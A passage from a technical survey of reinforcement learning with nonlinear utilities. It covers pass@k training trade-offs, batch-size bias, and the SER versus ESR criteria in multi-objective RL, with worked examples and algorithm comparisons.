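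For a single prompt, raising p increases both pass@1 and pass@k. The two objectives conflict because one network has to handle many prompts and can't raise p on all of them equally. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, this is 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so the same small increase in p raises pass@k about 60 times as much on the harder prompt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this reweighting of prompts to explain how training for pass@k can lower pass@1.

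*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a related effect when training also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by the same factor before rescaling. Compared with ordinary training, training on pass@k divides the effective penalty by k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p* is the success probability of the best policy. At k = 8 and p* = 0.5, the penalty is 16 times as strong, so training does little to raise a success rate that is already adequate.

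Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, tested the conflict by training the same model for different values of k. They used Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, and generated 16 responses per prompt. These are its percentage scores on held-out problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics:

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
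| k = 1 | 22.24 | 25.35 | 30.73 | 37.08 | 42.59 |
| k = 2 | 21.46 | 28.61 | 32.92 | 39.59 | 45.34 |
| k = 4 | 21.25 | 27.15 | 34.93 | 41.71 | 47.05 |
| k = 8 | 20.69 | 26.78 | 33.68 | 42.62 | 48.37 |

For each k up to 8, the model trained for that k scored highest on pass@k. Training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@8 by 5.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6. The standard errors, from three runs, are between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the gain is clear, but the loss is only about twice its standard error.

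There was no such trade-off on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where training for k = 8 raised Gemma2-9B's pass@1 from 2% to 27%. Walder and Karkhanis report that ordinary training had stalled on these puzzles, and suggest that pass@k helped the model explore. A several-trial objective can therefore help in training even when only one attempt will count. Nishimori and colleagues deliberately use it this way, and allow fractional numbers of attempts. On a set of small video games, their agents did best at about 1.2 to 1.4.

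Walder and Karkhanis trace their objective to work on code generation and on retrying, and don't discuss convex reinforcement learning. Comparing the definitions shows that their objective matches J_n. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the general form. Its "set reinforcement learning" gives one score to n independent trajectories, and includes only problems where scoring each trajectory separately can't produce the same objective. J_n with a nonlinear utility normally belongs to this class, but the class is broader. For example, the paper multiplies a set's average reward by a measure of how many trajectories differ, which may not be computable from the pooled occupancy alone.

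Some ways of judging several responses together favour giving the same answer every time. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes training for majority voting, where the model's most common answer has to be correct, and that utility isn't concave. With two possible answers and three votes, the chance of success is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that a single vote is correct. This is 0.65 for p = 0.6 but only 0.35 for p = 0.4. If one answer is right with probability 0.75 and the model has no further information, it should give that answer every time.

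### How the batch size can change the objective

A training program usually runs a batch of n episodes, computes F(d̂_n) from the visit counts and adjusts the policy. J_n(π) is defined as the average of F(d̂_n) over possible batches, so F(d̂_n) is an unbiased estimate of J_n(π). For concave F, however, it underestimates J_∞(π) on average by the Jensen gap. For smooth utilities this gap shrinks like 1/n, but can still affect which policy looks best.

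The same holds for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. A standard estimate multiplies the batch's utility by the sum of the slopes of the log-probabilities of all its actions:

∇J_n(π) = E[F(d̂_n) Σ_i Σ_t ∇log π(a_{i,t} | h_{i,t})],

where h_{i,t} is the history before step t of trial i. A designer who believes she is maximising J_∞ this way is actually maximising J_n, with n set by the batch size.

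Changing how the code groups episodes for scoring can change the objective, even if the utility and the number of episodes stay the same. Suppose a batch contains 32 episodes of Nishimori and colleagues' two-option problem, and the utility scores the answers tried. If the code pools all 32 episodes, the best probability of choosing the likelier option is 0.51. If it spreads them over eight machines that each pool four episodes, then averages the eight scores, the objective becomes J_4 and the best probability is 0.59. If it scores each episode separately, the objective is J_1 and the agent should always choose the likelier option.

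With an ordinary reward, none of these choices would matter, which helps to explain why the problem is easy to miss.

The designer can separate the batch size from the objective if the batch is large enough. To estimate J_k from n ≥ k independent episodes, she averages F over every subset of k episodes. For pass@k with c correct responses out of n, this gives the estimator that Walder and Karkhanis use:

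1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

*RSPO* (2025) contrasts the subset estimate with the "obvious" alternative of substituting c/n for p in the pass@k formula. If one of 16 responses is correct, the subset estimate of pass@8 is 0.50 and the substituted estimate is 0.40. The substituted estimate is too low on average, again because of Jensen's inequality.

Pooling also makes it hard to tell which episodes deserve credit, because a poor response gets the same score as a good one in the same group. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) measure how much each response improves on the best of k − 1 others. They then subtract a baseline that makes the credits in each batch add up to zero. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method, this reduced gradient variance by 77% on a small Llama model. It also improved average pass@256 on five mathematics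 benchmarks by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for a larger Qwen model.

Estimating J_∞ itself is harder. For F(d) = −‖d‖², the designer can split the batch into independent halves with occupancies x and y and use −x · y, which is unbiased because the expected value of x · y is ‖d^π‖². Entropy has no unbiased estimate from a fixed number of episodes, because the expected value of any estimate from n episodes is a polynomial of degree at most n in the trajectory probabilities, and entropy isn't a polynomial. The same reasoning explains why pass@k has no unbiased estimate from fewer than k responses, as Walder and Karkhanis prove.

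It also applies to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which maximises the average logarithm of each prompt's success rate. This is a utility of the expected success rate, like J_∞. Since

log p = −Σ_{k≥1} (1 − p)ᵏ/k,

it combines pass@k for every k, and n responses can give unbiased estimates of only the first n terms.

Keeping a running average of occupancies over many batches reduces the bias for J_∞, but it mixes in data from older policies. The same bias affects evaluation. The single-toss agent's average entropy rises with the number of pooled episodes, so entropy scores are comparable only if they are computed from the same number of episodes.

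## How does the same split appear in multi-objective reinforcement learning?

The utilities so far have scored how an agent divides its time among states. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent collects several kinds of reward, and the utility scores their totals. MORL researchers face the same choice between averaging first and scoring first, but have their own names for the two options.

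At each step the agent receives a vector r(s, a) with one entry per objective, where "objective" means one kind of reward, such as speed or safety, not a formula like J_1. The return vector R = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) is the sum of these vectors over a trial, with discounting if the problem has it. A utility function u turns a vector into a single score.

For example, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a cook who has a limited number of steps to catch fish at a river and gather wood in a forest. Each attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1, and each attempt to gather wood succeeds with probability 0.9. Walking between the two places takes one step. Grilling one fish takes two units of wood, so the utility is u = min(fish, ⌊wood/2⌋), where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down.

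### Three places to apply the utility

The designer can apply u to the average return, to each trial's return, or to each step's reward:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[R])
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(R)]
- Per-step scalarisation: E[Σ_t u(r_t)]

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) calls the third option "returns of scalarised rewards". With a linear utility, all three have the same optimal policies.

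Suppose the cook has 20 steps and tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to spend the whole evening fishing or gathering wood. On average she brings home 1 fish and 8.55 units of wood, so SER is 1. But she never brings home both on the same evening, so ESR is 0. This is the same as the single-toss policy in the two-rooms example. Per-step scalarisation gives 0 for every policy, because no single step yields both fish and wood.

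Per-step scalarisation can differ from SER and ESR even when nothing is random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the utility penalises distance from a target of (3, 3), and two steps give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). The rewards sum to the target, so SER and ESR are both 0. Per-step scalarisation scores each reward separately, and each misses the target and gets −1.515, for a total of −3.03.

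Per-step scalarisation suits goals where each moment matters separately. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car's collisions, where the risk of injury grows nonlinearly with the force of an impact, but many light bumps don't add up to one violent crash. Mathematically, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward u(r(s, a)), so it has no Jensen gap and needs no memory.

### Where the terms come from

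The 2014 survey names SER and ESR in its suggestions for future work. In its example, utility is the product of the returns on two objectives. One action is a gamble that leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) forever or one that gives (0, 3) forever. The other, safe action leads to a state that gives (1, 1) forever. With γ = 0.9, the safe action scores 81 under both criteria. The gamble scores 182.25 under SER but 0 under ESR, because one of its two returns is always zero.

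Roijers and colleagues wrote that SER was standard and that they knew of no work on ESR in multi-objective MDPs, although ESR seemed to fit many real problems better. Their example was medical treatment, where a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little of either, may look excellent on average but suit neither of them. Eight years later, Mutti and colleagues objected to the expected-occupancy objective on similar grounds.

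The 2018 paper presents what it describes as the first method for ESR. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) connects ESR to the older idea of expected utility, but still describes ESR as largely understudied. With a single objective, a concave utility function u makes the agent avoid risk and a convex u makes it seek risk.

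### The correspondence with occupancies

SER and ESR are J_∞ and J_1 in different notation. Suppose there is one objective per state, and the reward vector marks the current state with a 1 and has 0 everywhere else. Adding these vectors over T steps counts the visits to each state, so

R = T d̂_1 and E[R] = T d^π.

To score occupancies with F, set u(x) = F(x/T). Then

SER = u(E[R]) = F(d^π) = J_∞(π),

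ESR = E[u(R)] = E[F(d̂_1)] = J_1(π).

In an endless discounted problem, 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. If F also depends on actions, the reward vector marks state-action pairs instead.

The translation also works in the other direction. For any vector rewards, R = T Σ_{s,a} d̂_1(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the occupancy. Setting F(d) = u(T Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r(s, a)) therefore turns any SER problem into a J_∞ problem and any ESR problem into a J_1 problem, and F is concave whenever u is. If the reward for a given state and action is random, as in fishing, the state must first record which reward the agent got. Replacing a random reward with its mean leaves SER unchanged but can change ESR.

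The earlier results therefore carry over. SER is at least as high as ESR when u is concave. Some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for ESR over a finite horizon, with the accrued return (the rewards collected so far) replacing the running occupancy. But MORL utilities are often not concave (the product is one example), and when u is convex, ESR is at least as high as SER.

The two fields differ mainly in the size of the vector and how much the designer knows about the utility. In convex reinforcement learning, the vector has an entry for every state or state-action pair, and the designer knows the utility F, which may be entropy, for example. In MORL, the vector usually has only a few entries, one for each objective, but the utility is often unknown when the agent learns. Roijers and colleagues give a jet engine controller with eight objectives as an example of a problem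 with many objectives.

The agent needs less memory when there are fewer objectives. In the Taxi benchmark, the running occupancy has 3,000 entries, while an accrued return with two objectives has two. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain use this smaller memory in a version of the Bellman equation that includes the time and the accumulated reward.

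Even with two objectives, though, ESR can be hard to optimise. Suppose an agent goes through a list of numbers and adds each one to either objective, with utility log R₁ + log R₂. The utility reaches its upper bound only if the agent splits the list into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. Under SER, the agent can reach the same bound by tossing a fair coin for each number, because the two expected totals are then equal. As with subset sum, the hard cases involve very large numbers.

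### A choice among three outcomes

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from recorded data with nonlinear utilities, gives a small example in which SER and ESR lead to different choices. The first of two steps gives a reward of (0, 0). At the second, the agent chooses a reward of (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). The utility is u(R) = log R₁ + log R₂, which favours balanced outcomes.

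Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three choices. The expected return is

(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃, p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃).

The entries of the expected return vector add up to 10 − 2p₂, so their product reaches its maximum of 25 only when p₂ = 0 and p₁ = p₃ = ½. Under SER, the best policy is therefore to flip a fair coin between the two extremes. Under ESR, which scores each outcome separately, the best choice is (4, 4).

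| Policy | Expected return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

The coin's Jensen gap is log 25 − log 9, or about 1.02 with natural logarithms. A designer who optimises SER but cares about ESR loses log 16 − log 9, about 0.58.

A weighted sum of the objectives can't produce the ESR choice either. If the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4, and at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more.

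### Making the first reward random

In their appendix, Kim and colleagues change the first reward to (2, 0) to show that ESR needs memory. The three possible returns become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with utilities log 11, log 24 and log 27, so the best choice shifts from (4, 4) to (1, 9). They conclude that the optimal policy is non-Markovian.

The calculation is correct and shows that the best action depends on the accrued return. But the first reward is the same in every trial, so an agent that always chooses (1, 9) is optimal without memory. As in the hub example, memory helps only if the past can differ between trials.

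In a slightly modified version of the example, the first reward is (2, 0) or (0, 2), each with probability ½. Either way, the agent reaches the same state, where it chooses to add (8, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 8). An agent that remembers the first reward can add 8 to the other objective, so it always ends with (2, 8) or (8, 2).

| Policy | Expected return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory: add 8 to the other objective | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 16 |
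| Without memory: fair coin between (8, 0) and (0, 8) | (5, 5) | log 25 | −∞ |
| Without memory: always (3, 3) | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 15 |

The blind coin gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) in half of all trials, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its expected utility under ESR is minus infinity. The same is true of any memoryless policy that sometimes picks (8, 0) or (0, 8), so the best memoryless choice under ESR is (3, 3). Under SER, the blind coin does exactly as well as the policy with memory.

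The loss from giving up memory is small here, at log 16 − log 15 ≈ 0.065. The earlier bound on this loss, the Jensen gap of the memoryless twin, is uninformative because the twin is the blind coin, whose gap is infinite.

### Why SER needs a coin but no memory

SER is J_∞ in different notation, so for any policy, the memoryless policy with the same expected occupancy has the same SER, whatever the utility. Memory therefore can't improve the best achievable SER when all randomised policies are allowed. In infinite-horizon discounted problems, the policy doesn't need to track the time step either, because for any policy there is a stationary one with the same discounted occupancy.

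Maximizing the utility of expected returns may require a randomized policy. The achievable expected returns form a convex region, and deterministic policies achieve its corners. A linear utility always has a maximum at a corner, but a nonlinear one may be maximized only between corners. In Kim and colleagues' example, (5, 5) lies halfway between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

Roijers and colleagues explain in the survey that mixture policies, which randomise only once, like the single-toss policy, are enough under SER. With m objectives and an increasing utility, the agent never needs to mix more than m policies. Under ESR, a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, so a mixture can't beat its best member.

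### Why some papers add memory for SER

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless write that nonlinear utilities require adding the accrued reward to the state under both ESR and SER. This can make sense if the policy has to be deterministic. For example, Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by tossing a coin may be inappropriate.

When a policy can't randomise, letting its actions depend on the time step can improve the return. The survey adapts an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives a return of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. A stationary policy can't alternate, but if it may randomise, choosing between the first two actions with equal probability at each step gives an expected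 return of (15, 15).

Memory can also replace the coin flip. In the example with a random first reward, the best deterministic policy without memory has an SER of log 16. A deterministic policy with memory reaches log 25 because it can base its next action on the first reward, which is already random.

The survey also claims that reward history can help when randomisation is allowed, but its example supports this for ESR and not for SER, which the survey uses to define its utilities. In the example, utility is the smaller of two reward totals. The agent arrives with (5, 0) or (3, 3), which we take to be equally likely, and can add (0, 5) or (4, 4). If it adds (0, 5) to the first and (4, 4) to the second, its expected return is (6, 6), so its SER is 6. An agent that ignores the history and chooses each action with probability 1/2 has the same expected return, and so the same SER. Under ESR,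 using the history raises the best score from 5.5 to 6.

The learning algorithm can also require added memory. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a form of Q-learning that picks the best-looking action in each state separately. To apply a nonlinear utility, the algorithm has to add the rewards the agent has already collected to those it expects to collect. For SER, it uses the expected value of the earlier rewards instead of the rewards actually received.

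Ding and colleagues explain that this still isn't enough, because under SER the right action also depends on what happens in other trials. In their test problem, a trader flies from planet A to planet B and back, and wants the shortest average time with at least an 88% chance of success. For each leg she can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that fails 10% of the time, or an instant teleport that fails 15% of the time. Under the best deterministic policy, she takes the direct route out and the slow route back. The round trip then succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

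An agent at planet B that looks only ahead takes the direct route home, because that route succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold. With that route home, only the slow outward route meets the target, for an average of 19.9 units. The agent can't tell from the rewards accrued on the way to B that some trips failed before they got there.

A memoryless randomized policy does better than either policy. If the trader teleports out with probability 0.8, takes the slow route out with probability 0.2, and always returns by the slow route, she succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 time units on average.

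### Solution sets for an unknown utility

If the designer doesn't know the utility during training, she can compute a set of policies and choose among them later. The set should contain a best policy for every utility she might have. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport system that trades off delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily.

Under SER, the standard tool is Pareto dominance. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose expected returns no other policy dominates. If u is strictly increasing in every objective, any policy that maximises SER is on the front.

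The designer often doesn't have to store the whole front. If policies may randomise, she can store a set of deterministic stationary policies that includes a best one for every weighted sum, and mix them as needed. In Kim and colleagues' example, storing (9, 1) and (1, 9) is enough. Roijers and colleagues point out that she needs a full Pareto set only if u may be nonlinear and policies must be deterministic.

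Under ESR, the Pareto front of expected returns can leave out the best policy. Choosing (4, 4) is optimal for log R₁ + log R₂, but the fair coin's expected return of (5, 5) dominates it, so an algorithm that compares expected returns would discard the optimal policy.

The same thing can happen with a utility that favours risk. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The expected returns are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first lottery dominates. But with u = R₁² + R₂², the second has the higher ESR, 19.4 against 19, because squaring gives the rare 10 a large weight.

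Constructing a solution set for ESR therefore requires comparing whole distributions of returns. Hayes and colleagues base theirs on first-order stochastic dominance. With one objective, a random return X dominates another, Y, if for each threshold X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it. Every increasing utility function then gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. They extend this to vector returns as ESR dominance. X ESR-dominates Y if, for every increasing utility function, the utility of X is at least as likely as that of Y to exceed each level, and more likely to exceed some level. The ESR set contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates.

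Nobody can check every utility, so Hayes and colleagues also give a test that uses cumulative distribution functions. F_X(v) is the probability that every entry of X is at most the matching entry of v. In the test, X dominates Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, with strict inequality for at least one v. With two objectives, this test is not equivalent to the definition, although Hayes and colleagues present it as equivalent.

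The cook's dinner is a counterexample. Suppose plan X yields either one fish and no wood or two units of wood and no fish, while plan Y yields either nothing or one fish and two units of wood. In each plan, the two outcomes are equally likely. X passes the test against Y, because F_X and F_Y differ only where v has no fish and less than two units of wood, and there F_X is 0 and F_Y is ½. Yet X never provides a grilled fish, while Y does half the time. Adding a small bonus for each fish and each unit of wood makes the utility strictly increasing without changing the ranking.

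The theorem behind the test assumes that having more of one objective never makes the other more valuable (∂²u/∂R₁∂R₂ ≤ 0). The logarithmic utility satisfies this assumption because its cross-derivative is zero. Utilities for goals that need two things together, like fish and wood, violate this assumption, so the test can discard the best policy for them. A test that works for every increasing utility has to check that X is at least as likely as Y to land in every set of outcomes that contains all improvements on its members. Neither plan dominates the other under this test, so the designer should keep both.

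In *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Rodriguez-Soto (2026) credits a related solution set, the distributional undominated set, to Röpke and colleagues (2023). It contains the policies whose return distributions no other policy stochastically dominates. Rodriguez-Soto notes that this set contains the Pareto front. It can also include policies that the front leaves out, such as (4, 4), which the coin doesn't dominate because it has a 50% chance of giving only 1 on the first objective. Rodriguez-Soto also defines dominance by comparing cumulative distribution functions, and says that anyone with a strictly increasing utility would prefer the dominant policy. But the two dinner plans are a counterexample to this claim too.

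Methods for learning such sets are recent. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) propose what they describe as the first value-based algorithm that learns several policies under ESR. Rodriguez-Soto adds that some utilities have no optimal policy, even with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the agent can choose between rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and u = R₁ + R₂/2 plus a bonus of 1 if R₂ is above zero. Under SER, the score rises towards 2 as the probability of choosing (1, 0) approaches 1, but drops to 1 when that probability equals 1. For every policy that earns the bonus, another scores slightly higher, so no finite set of policies can contain a best one for this utility.

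## How are policies found for each multi-objective criterion, and for goals that combine them?

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the reward for the next step and the value of what follows. This split fails under both ESR and SER when the utility is nonlinear. Under ESR, the best action depends on what the agent has already collected in the current trial, so the agent can use the equation again if it keeps track of its accrued return. Under SER, the best action depends on what happens in other trials, so no record of the current trial is enough.

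### Restoring the Bellman equation for ESR

Write c for the accrued return and R⁺ for the return still to come. If u is a weighted sum, u(c + R⁺) = u(c) + u(R⁺), so the agent can ignore c and plan for the future alone. For a nonlinear u, Hayes and colleagues write the failure in one line, which in this notation is

max E[u(c + R⁺)] ≠ u(c) + max E[u(R⁺)].

Suppose the cook from the previous section is in the forest with two steps left. She can't get a fish and two units of wood in two steps, so an algorithm that scores only future rewards gives every action a value of zero. But if she already has two units of wood, she should walk to the river, which gives her a 10% chance of dinner. If she has one fish and one unit of wood, she should stay, which gives her a 99% chance.

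Adding c and the step number t to the state fixes this. Let W(s, c, t) be the best expected utility the agent can still achieve. Then W(s, c, T) = u(c) at the end of the trial, and before that

W(s, c, t) = max_a E[W(s′, c + r, t + 1)].

This is the occupancy MDP with a shorter vector. In a 20-step evening, the cook can face at most 3,080 combinations of place, step and accrued return, few enough that a computer can solve her problem exactly.

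An agent may not need memory even when the inequality holds. For example, if u(R) = exp(w · R), then u(c + R⁺) = u(c)u(R⁺). Since u(c) is positive and the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

When rewards are real numbers, c can take too many values for a table. Peng, Tian and Fain give a provable approximation for ESR based on the accrued reward. The rounding argument used earlier for occupancies shows why such an approximation is possible. If the planner rounds the rewards for m objectives to the nearest multiple of δ, the resulting policy is within LmTδ of optimal for an L-Lipschitz utility. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rounded accrued return has at most (T/δ + 1)^m values, which is manageable for two or three objectives but not for twenty.

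### Learning and search under ESR

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé's 2018 paper introduced expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), which learns from complete trials without a model of the environment. The policy takes the accrued return and the step number as inputs, and training follows the gradient

∇ESR = E[u(R) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t, c_t, t)].

An ordinary policy gradient can weight each action by just the rewards that come after it, because the action can't affect earlier ones. EUPG has to use the whole return, because the earlier rewards affect how much the later ones add to utility. Every action in a trial therefore gets the same weight, u(R), which makes the gradient estimate noisy.

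Hayes and colleagues instead use tree search, with planners much like the one Santos and colleagues built for occupancies. At the end of each simulated trial, the planners add the accrued return to the simulated future return, apply u, and update the estimates for the actions along the path. NLU-MCTS favours actions with a high average utility or few visits. DMCTS keeps about 100 running averages for every action and adds the latest result to each one with probability one half. To choose an action, it draws one of each action's averages at random and takes the action with the highest draw. The averages for a rarely tried action differ from each other, so sometimes that action has the highest draw and gets explored.

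Hayes and colleagues tested both planners on a 13-step version of the cook's problem, with success probabilities of 0.25 for fish and 0.65 for wood. Over ten runs of 10,000 episodes, DMCTS did best, followed by NLU-MCTS and EUPG. C51, which learns the distribution of future returns, never found a stable policy. But it was given the utility of each step's reward, which is always zero in this problem, so its failure is evidence against per-step scalarisation rather than against learning distributions.

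On a harder problem, scheduling a city's power generators for 24 hours with a storm in the forecast, the final utilities were −1.54 × 10²¹ for DMCTS, −1.75 × 10²¹ for EUPG and −1.80 × 10²¹ for NLU-MCTS. Tree search learned faster than EUPG, but only DMCTS reached a higher final utility. Both tree search methods need a simulator, which EUPG doesn't.

### Why SER needs the whole policy at once

SER is a function of expected occupancy, so when u is concave, the designer can use the concave programme for J_∞. Some non-concave utilities are also manageable. For example, the space trader's problem from the previous section is a linear programme over occupancies, and its solution is the randomised policy described there.

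For problems too large to solve this way, the chain rule suggests a learning method. With v = E[R],

∇u(v) = Σ_i (∂u/∂v_i) ∇v_i,

so at any moment SER looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with the weights ∂u/∂v_i. These weights change as the policy changes. In Kim and colleagues' example with outcomes (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), an agent that always chooses (9, 1) has weights of 1/9 and 1. Under those weights (1, 9) scores 9.1 and (9, 1) scores only 2. If the agent switches completely to (1, 9), the weights reverse and it should switch back. Only small adjustments, or averaging over past policies, lead it to the fair coin.

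Q-learning makes complete switches because it chooses the action that looks best in each state separately. Ding and colleagues measured how often this fails on the trader's problem. They ran each method 20 times for 20,000 episodes and counted the runs that ended with the best deterministic policy, which is to fly direct on the way out and take the slow route home.

| Method | Successful runs out of 20 |
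|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning for SER | 1 |
| Same, with the learning rate decaying to zero | 0 |
| Penalty of −1 for a failed trip | 10 |
| Same penalty, with a decaying learning rate | 20 |
| Same penalty, with an extra state that delays it | 0 |
| Q-learning with statistics from other episodes | 15 |

Standard Q-learning usually chose the slow route out and the direct route home, the mistake described in the previous section. With a decaying learning rate, which removes most of the noise from the value estimates, it made this mistake in all 20 runs, so its one success under the standard settings was luck.

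The penalty works because it gives the agent some information about failed trips. After a direct flight out, the agent arrives at planet B with an expected accrued reward of −0.1 for success. Adding the 0.8 it expects from a direct flight home gives 0.7, below the rescaled threshold of 0.76, so the agent takes the slow route. Ding and colleagues then added a state that delays the penalty. The expected accrued reward at planet B went back to zero, and the method failed in every run.

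Their own algorithm, MOSS, estimates the value of an action over all trials, including those that never reach the current state:

U(a) = p(P + Q(a)) + (1 − p)E′.

Here p is the share of trials that reach the state, P is the average return those trials have accrued on arrival, Q(a) is the expected future return after action a, and E′ is the average return of the trials that don't reach the state. After a direct flight out, a direct flight home gives a success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent correctly rejects it. The five runs that missed the target all ended with policies that succeed only 85% of the time.

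Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, also let the agent commit to a whole route at the start. This reliably finds the best deterministic policy but doesn't scale, because two flights with three choices each give nine routes and ten flights would give 59,049. None of these methods searches for the randomised policy, which is faster than every deterministic policy that meets the 88% target.

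### One form for both criteria

Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in the aggregation-expectation-transformation (AET) form,

J(π) = G(E[F(R)]).

F turns each trial's return into one or more utilities, the expectation averages them over trials, and G combines the averages into a score. This reduces to SER with utility G when F(R) = R, and to ESR when G is a sum. When both F and G are nonlinear, the form covers goals that neither criterion captures, such as having a robot specialise in one direction within each trial but divide its trials between two directions.

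To optimise this, Kim and colleagues add the accrued return and step number to the state, giving s̃ = (s, c, t), and pay the agent the change in F at every step:

r̃ = F(c + r) − F(c).

The first step pays F(r₀), with nothing subtracted. The rewards over a trial then telescope,

F(r₀) + [F(r₀ + r₁) − F(r₀)] + … = F(R),

because everything except the last term cancels. The cook, for example, gets 1 whenever she completes a meal and 0 otherwise. An algorithm using these rewards can ignore those from before an action, which EUPG can't do. But it still pays nothing for the preparation, such as gathering the first unit of wood.

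Let d_t(s̃, a) be the probability of being in augmented state s̃ and taking action a at step t. The problem becomes

maximise G(Σ_t Σ_{s̃,a} d_t(s̃, a) r̃(s̃, a)),

subject to d ≥ 0, the given starting distribution, and

Σ_a′ d_{t+1}(s̃′, a′) = Σ_{s̃,a} d_t(s̃, a) P(s̃′ | s̃, a).

F affects only the constants r̃, so this is a concave programme whenever G is concave, even if F is not. The single-trial hardness results still apply, because the number of augmented states can grow exponentially with the horizon. The best policy may need memory because of F and randomness because of G.

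Kim and colleagues also define the balanced scalarised return, a family of goals that runs from ESR at α = 0 to SER at α = 1. It uses F(x) = (x^α − 1)/α for each objective and G(v) = Σ_i (v_i^{1−α} − 1)/(1 − α), with logarithms replacing the fractions where they would divide by zero. In the three-outcome example, the agent only needs to compare the average of x^α, which is (9^α + 1)/2 for the fair coin and 4^α for (4, 4). Both equal 2 at α = ½. The agent should choose (4, 4) when α is smaller than this and the coin when it is larger.

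If G is concave and increasing, a designer with a good ESR solver can also solve these problems more simply, by training a few policies under different weights and choosing one at random at the start of each trial. As under SER, if F has n entries, some mixture of at most n policies is optimal. Each policy in it maximises a weighted sum of the expected utilities, which is an ordinary ESR problem.

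### The offline experiments

The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose, AETDICE, works offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of recorded trials. It estimates how much more often the best policy would visit each augmented state-action pair than the data do, then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions with these ratios as weights. With the penalty used in the experiments, the ratio is

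w = max(0, 1 + e/β), where e = μ · r̃ + E[ν(s̃′)] − ν(s̃).

The learned function ν is a value estimate, β sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the data, and μ holds the weights on the utilities. At the optimum, μ is the gradient of G, the same changing weights that appear in the chain rule for SER.

Kim and colleagues introduce a separate variable for the expected utilities so that training never applies G to a sample average, which would bias the estimate by Jensen's inequality. But the algorithm replaces E[ν(s̃′)], which is inside a convex function, with the value at the one recorded next state, and this causes a similar bias when transitions are random. The main experiments use mazes, a grid and simulated robots with largely predictable movement, so they provide little evidence of how much this second bias matters.

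The baselines were OptiDICE, which maximises weighted sums; FairDICE, which handles SER; and ESR-IQL, a standard offline algorithm that Kim and colleagues ran on the augmented states. In a 50-step taxi task with two groups of passengers, the policy trained for ESR served both groups in the same trial, while the one trained for SER served only one group per trial, and which group it served varied between trials. The AETDICE policy trained for ESR scored 1.20 on ESR and 1.13 on SER, the one trained for α = ½ scored 0.19 and 1.75, and the one trained for SER scored 0.11 and 1.80. The ESR and SER scales aren't comparable, because with a shared concave utility no policy could score higher on ESR than on SER, as the ESR-trained policy did.

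Kim and colleagues present the taxi as evidence that the best policy depends on past rewards. But the taxi always starts in the same place, and they describe no randomness in its moves, so tracking the step count rather than past rewards would be enough for ESR.

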